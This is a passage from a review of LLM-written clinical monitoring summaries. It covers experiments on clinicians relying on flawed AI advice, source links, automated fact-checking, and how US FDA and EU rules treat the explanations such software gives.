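The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 points above those without help and 7.2 points above those with the diagnosis only. Spitzer and colleagues think this is because the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. The last column doesn't support that, because radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with hardly any. Radiologists given the list of five did much worse, possibly because a list looks complete and discourages the reader from thinking of a sixth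 possibility.

The comparisons in that column are rough because they are based on four to seven wrong diagnoses per group, and these were not all for the same patients. The figures also count everyone who gave the same answer as GPT-4, including radiologists who would have made the mistake unaided. Tsai and colleagues measured that share for their ECGs and found it was a third.

Spitzer and colleagues also report that when GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, radiologists diagnosed correctly 94.0% of the time if the explanation contained an error and 90.8% if it did not. Either they did not notice the errors, or they noticed and relied on their own reading of the scan. The difference doesn't matter in a test that scores only the diagnosis, but it does in a monitoring summary, where a false reason can cause harm even if the conclusion is right. For example, a nurse who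 correctly decides to phone a patient, but believes a summary that reports a fever nobody measured, may ask the wrong questions and write the fever into the record.

### Links to the source

Clinicians who help design monitoring summaries regularly ask for each statement to link to its evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how physicians use such links. Their system, CORA, answers dermatology questions and displays the guideline and textbook passages it based each answer on. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first on their own. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and decided whether to change their own answer.

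The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they disagreed with CORA, their response depended heavily on what they thought of its sources.

| Physician's view of the sources | CORA right, physician wrong at first: adopted CORA's answer | CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
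| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when the sources looked irrelevant, but they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the physicians did not reliably distinguish passages that were only about the right disease or drug from passages that contained the fact needed to answer the question.

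The second column is based on 48 decisions. The study did not vary the sources or include a group that saw the answers without them, so it can't show that the sources caused the bad decisions or the overall improvement. Physicians also rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously. The experiment does show that a physician's approval of a source is poor protection against a wrong answer.

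A link in a monitoring summary leads to the patient's own readings, which are better evidence than a textbook passage. But a reader who has just confirmed a number there may become less critical of the cause given in the next sentence, which the chart can't confirm. The ECG studies are also a reason to expect only modest benefit from links, since a doctor can still accept a false statement about a tracing that is in front of them.

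Clinicians can catch a wrong explanation by checking it against the patient's record. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary-care records. One AI summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to "worsening control". The rater opened the full record and found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test that could have shown worse control. Invented causes like this one sound plausible. But the rater's task was to look for faults, which is different from the task of a clinician with a full list of patients.

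### Judging first, and showing uncertainty

Another remedy is to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the software's. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomising the order. In one condition, participants decided first and then saw the AI's suggestion. In the other, they saw the suggestion from the start, then reviewed the case again with it hidden. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. Among physicians with LLM explanations, the proportion of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first.

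This is weak evidence for judging first. Each of the eight conditions had only about 19 of the 153 physicians, so a difference of 19 points is roughly four physicians. The "deferential" label is also crude for a task this difficult. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of failing both of two cases where the AI was wrong, and could easily be counted as deferential. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

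Making a judgement before seeing the system's answer is not enough to keep users from being misled. All of CORA's users committed to an answer first, and some still gave up a correct one. The endocrinologist who tested REVEAL also judged first and never changed a judgement, but this was only one person judging a handful of cases.

Anything that makes clinicians less open to bad advice, such as judging the data before they read the summary, may also make them less open to good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnosis significantly if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, and hardly at all if they saw them afterwards. In a monitoring service, judging first would also take up much of the time that a summary saves, because staff would have to read the chart. That may be worth the time for a decision to send a patient home, or for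 a random sample of cases that a service uses to check its staff and software.

Displaying the system's uncertainty is so far mainly a proposal in these papers. Xu and colleagues recommend it for lay users, and Spitzer and colleagues call for research on how to measure an LLM's uncertainty. In the dermatology experiment, the plain predictions came with a confidence figure, but lay people's accuracy still fell by 14.6 points when the prediction was wrong. The experiment was not designed to isolate the figure's effect, so accuracy might have fallen further without it. A confidence figure can only help if it is lower when the system is wrong. It also needs to refer to a specific claim, since the data can clearly show that a patient's heart rate rose without showing why.

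A more radical option is to describe the patient's condition without recommending anything. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested this for time-critical emergencies. Participants worked through cases with no AI, with an AI synthesis of the patient's information, or with the synthesis and a recommendation. The type of support affected diagnostic accuracy overall, but the synthesis alone was not significantly better than no AI, and adding a recommendation to it made no significant difference. The researchers also detected no effect of whether the recommendation was correct. This is encouraging, but the other experiments with wrong advice did find an effect.

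### Checking each statement automatically

The usual safeguard is a clinician who reads the text and corrects it. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use AI to write up their consultations. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documents. While 41% corrected nearly all of them, 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. These figures are the doctors' own estimates and can include only the errors they noticed. The doctors had also taken part in the consultations, so they could compare the text with their memory.

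Software could do some of this checking by comparing each sentence with the record. *CuraView* (2026) describes a system that does this for hospital discharge summaries. Its developers tested it on summaries that Meditron-7B, an LLM trained on medical texts, wrote for 25 patients. The system flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%) as unsupported and classed 38 of those as invented facts. No physician confirmed the flags, and the developers describe the 29% as a screening estimate.

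Others have proposed similar systems. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a checker that uses no LLM, so it can't invent things as an LLM does. *AgenticSum* (2026) also rewrites the unsupported passages. In a survey, its developers showed people a clinical note with an ordinary LLM summary and a revised one, and asked how serious the invented content was in each, which measured their opinions of the text rather than their decisions.

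Flags could also do harm, so it is worth testing how they affect clinicians' decisions. Suppose 5% of sentences are false, and a checker flags 90% of the false sentences and 10% of the true ones. In 1,000 sentences, it would correctly flag 45 of the 50 false ones and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 true ones. About two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms, and staff might learn to ignore them. The five unflagged false sentences could become more dangerous, because a reader may take the missing flag as approval, much as CORA's users took a relevant-looking source as proof. Researchers could measure both effects by planting errors in summaries and giving clinicians the same text with correct flags, with some flags missing, or with no flags.

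Except for some of the missed ECG findings, the errors in these experiments were wrong answers that a clinician could see and question. Checking each sentence would not reveal an omission, such as the faulty sensor readings that BT-45 left out of its summaries.

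## What medical-device rules require of the explanation

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a program's advice helps determine whether the program is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that a device is safe and effective, often before the manufacturer may sell it. In December 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. One condition of the exclusion is that the clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation. A clear explanation is not enough to exempt a monitoring system, because the software must also meet three other conditions, and most monitoring software fails the first.

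### The four criteria

The law is one long sentence in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*. The FDA's guidance for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), divides it into four criteria. Software must meet all four to fall outside the definition of a device.

| Criterion | What the law requires | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
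| 1. Input | The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system", such as a sensor | Searching glucose-monitor readings for lows |
| 2. Information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline | Basing a diagnosis on information from unverified sources |
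| 3. Recommendation | It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Calculating an insulin dose for a patient to take |
| 4. Review | It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on it | Sounding an alarm for sepsis, which demands immediate action |

Under the first criterion, the FDA uses "pattern" to mean multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. A series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, while a single laboratory glucose result is medical information. Separate measurements, such as routine vital signs at clinic visits, generally don't form a pattern by themselves.

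The FDA accepts that there is a continuum and gives examples instead of a cut-off. Software that looks for deterioration in hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings fails the first criterion, even if the readings come from the patient's electronic record. Software that predicts heart-failure admissions from daily readings is also a device, but the FDA cites only the third and fourth criteria as reasons, so daily readings seem to pass the first. A developer whose software uses four readings a day cannot be sure whether it passes.

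Limiting an explanation to plain description probably doesn't exempt the software from device rules. The FDA counts measuring an electrocardiogram's (ECG's) variation from a baseline as analysis, so a sentence reporting that a patient's heart rate has risen by 6 bpm would probably count too. A separate exclusion in the U.S. Code covers software that only stores, transfers or displays device data without interpreting or analysing them. A program that redraws a heart-rate chart could therefore be exempt even if one that describes the chart in words is not.

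### Two invented products

NoteBrief summarises typed notes. A cardiologist opens it before a routine appointment with a heart-failure patient and reads:

> Notes from March and June record increasing breathlessness on stairs. Ankle swelling is new in June. The notes contain no weight measurements since March. Follow-up options in the guideline include a medication review and a heart scan.

Each sentence links to a note or to the guideline.

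PulseBrief interprets continuous heart-rate data from a medical sensor on the patient's chest. It writes for the same cardiologist:

> Resting heart rate has averaged 92 bpm since Tuesday, up from 74 bpm the week before. The sensor recorded 96% of this period. Possible causes include infection, dehydration and a change of medication.

The cardiologist can open every reading and see the rule that detected the rise.

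| Criterion | NoteBrief | PulseBrief |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | Passes: it reads what clinicians wrote | Fails: it analyses repeated sensor measurements |
| 2. Information | Passes: notes and guidelines are medical information | Fails: the FDA does not treat a pattern as medical information |
| 3. Recommendation | Passes: it gives a professional options to consider | Passes: it gives a professional several possibilities |
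| 4. Review | Passes if its documentation is adequate | Passes if its documentation is adequate and the decision is not urgent |

PulseBrief is a device even though its explanation is at least as good as NoteBrief's. Better wording or more links can't change this, because the first criterion concerns what the software analyses, not the explanation it gives.

Whether software is regulated as a medical device can depend on who interpreted the data. If a nurse looks at the heart-rate chart and types "heart rate up since Tuesday", NoteBrief can include that in its summary. The FDA makes a similar distinction in radiology, where software that summarises a radiologist's findings can avoid regulation but software that analyses the scan can't.

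NoteBrief could also become a device if its output changed. If it wrote "Probable sepsis, give antibiotics now", it would fail the third and fourth criteria even if it analysed no signal. A version for patients would fail the third criterion. BT-Nurse, the newborn-care system that combined nurses' typed entries with hourly observations, would probably fail the first if a company sold it in the United States today. Sentinel, which grades home readings, would have difficulty meeting the fourth because some of its grades call for contact within an hour.

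If a company sold NoteBrief and PulseBrief as one product, the FDA still could not regulate the note summary as a device, but the U.S. Code allows it to assess how the summary affects the heart-rate function. The government can also bring exempt decision-support software back under regulation if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely. It must first publish a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comment.

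### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, makes a minor correction to a version issued on 6 January. That version replaced guidance from 2022, which critics thought imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The four statutory criteria are unchanged, since only Congress can change them. The guidance is not binding, but it describes how the FDA intends to apply the law.

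The most important change is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single answer, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA still interprets the third criterion as allowing a list of options but not one specific diagnosis or treatment, so this software is legally a device. The FDA could therefore change the policy without a new law.

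The policy also covers some risk scores, such as a program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA still intends to regulate it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a transcript of a public briefing in March, explains that the clinician would not have enough time to consider the basis of such a prediction. Officials added that not every warning about the next 24 hours fails for this reason. The revised guidance considers time pressure only under the fourth criterion, and an alert is not automatically a device.

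### What a clinician must be able to review

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, the inputs, and the quality those inputs need. It should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data the developers used, and how well the algorithm performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should include relevant facts and anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted readings. In one example the FDA considers acceptable, software that analyses a lung patient's daily steps reports the number of days without data.

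All this could overwhelm a busy reader, so the revised guidance also recommends putting the most decision-relevant information first and making further detail available. A short summary with links, which clinicians asked for in the remote-monitoring studies, fits this advice.

In another of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It still fails the fourth criterion, partly because the clinician can't see which key variables influenced the recommendation. This is close to requiring that the explanation be faithful to the model. An LLM can easily list plausible variables that did not drive its answer, so a developer who relies on such a list may give clinicians the wrong reasons to review.

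At the March briefing, the FDA confirmed that LLM software can meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. Officials had no specific recommendations on what usability testing would demonstrate this, though the agency may ask for such tests. This gap is significant because the legal test is whether the manufacturer intends to enable review, while in the experiments with wrong advice, clinicians often accepted errors they could have questioned. A decision test with planted errors and omissions would be better evidence than a survey in which clinicians call the explanation clear.

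### The FDA's questions about generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the class of models that includes LLMs. The agency invited comments until 19 October and said the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy.

The paper describes risk on two axes: the severity of the consequences if someone relies on a wrong output, and how independently the software acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) divides the second axis into four levels: non-directive, action-directing, acting under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. For the heart-failure patient with rapid weight gain, "Weight is 72.1 kg, up from 66.8–68.8 kg" would be non-directive, while "The patient needs urgent contact, within 24 hours" would be action-directing.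 According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA treats the difference as a continuum and judges an output by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make it less directive.

The FDA is considering an approach to testing devices before sale that is modelled on how doctors qualify. Devices would first be tested against benchmarks in up to ten areas. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists tests for excessive reassurance, false confidence, implausible values and automation bias. Several faults in monitoring summaries fall into these categories, such as explaining an impossible amount of sleep instead of questioning it. Omission from a summary is not one of the ten headings, although a test of whether software recognises dangerous situations could include it.

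The manufacturer would then confirm the results under realistic conditions. The options range from testing on past patient data to running a prospective trial, and include "shadow deployment", in which the software runs on a live service but staff don't see its output. Shadow deployment could reveal faults like BT-Nurse's misread database table without risk to patients, but it can't show whether the text misleads clinicians, because they don't read it.

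The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that studies before sale test one version on one population and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring would cover more texts, but it can be slow to find rare errors. Suppose a service produces 1,000 summaries a day, 0.1% of them are harmful, and clinicians review a random 1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful summary, they would need to read 3,000, which would take 300 days. By then the service would have sent out about 300 harmful summaries. Automatically checking every summary against a list of events would find many omissions sooner.

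Monitoring is also necessary because the LLM inside a product can change. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate updates by an outside model developer. A prompt that limits overreach in one model may be much less effective in another, as the audit of explanations about students found. A manufacturer would therefore have to repeat its tests after an update.

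### Responses to the discussion paper

ATA Action, the advocacy arm of the American Telemedicine Association, supports the two-axis framework. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the group wants the FDA to compare a device with the care a patient would realistically receive without it. In rural or poor areas, this may be a wait of several months or no care at all. The argument is reasonable for a monitoring service where nobody has time to read the charts. But a comparison is still needed, because a summary that wrongly reports a quiet week could stop a worried patient from seeking help.

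Lenz, a device-regulation specialist, objects that the paper discusses how to test software without explaining how manufacturers should define what the software must do. For a monitoring summary, manufacturers would have to decide which events it must include before counting how many it missed. The same text could pass or fail depending on the definition, as with the blood-pressure limits in the dementia benchmark. Lenz also doubts that the FDA will readily accept less evidence before a device is sold, because it has been reluctant to do so in practice.

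According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's paper leaves open which generative AI functions are devices and how much evidence each level of risk would require. Formal policy could take months or years. Until then, the four criteria determine whether a product like PulseBrief is a device.

### Duties in the European Union

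European law treats explanation as a duty for regulated products, not as a way to avoid regulation. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment, or monitors bodily processes, generally needs an independent assessment under the EU's medical-device rules. If it uses AI, that requirement also makes it "high-risk" under the AI Act of 2024. Article 13 of the Act requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, along with instructions that describe the system's accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, understand its limits, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since even physicians trained in AI did worse with flawed advice from ChatGPT. The Act as passed applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed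 delaying that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers should check the amended timetable.
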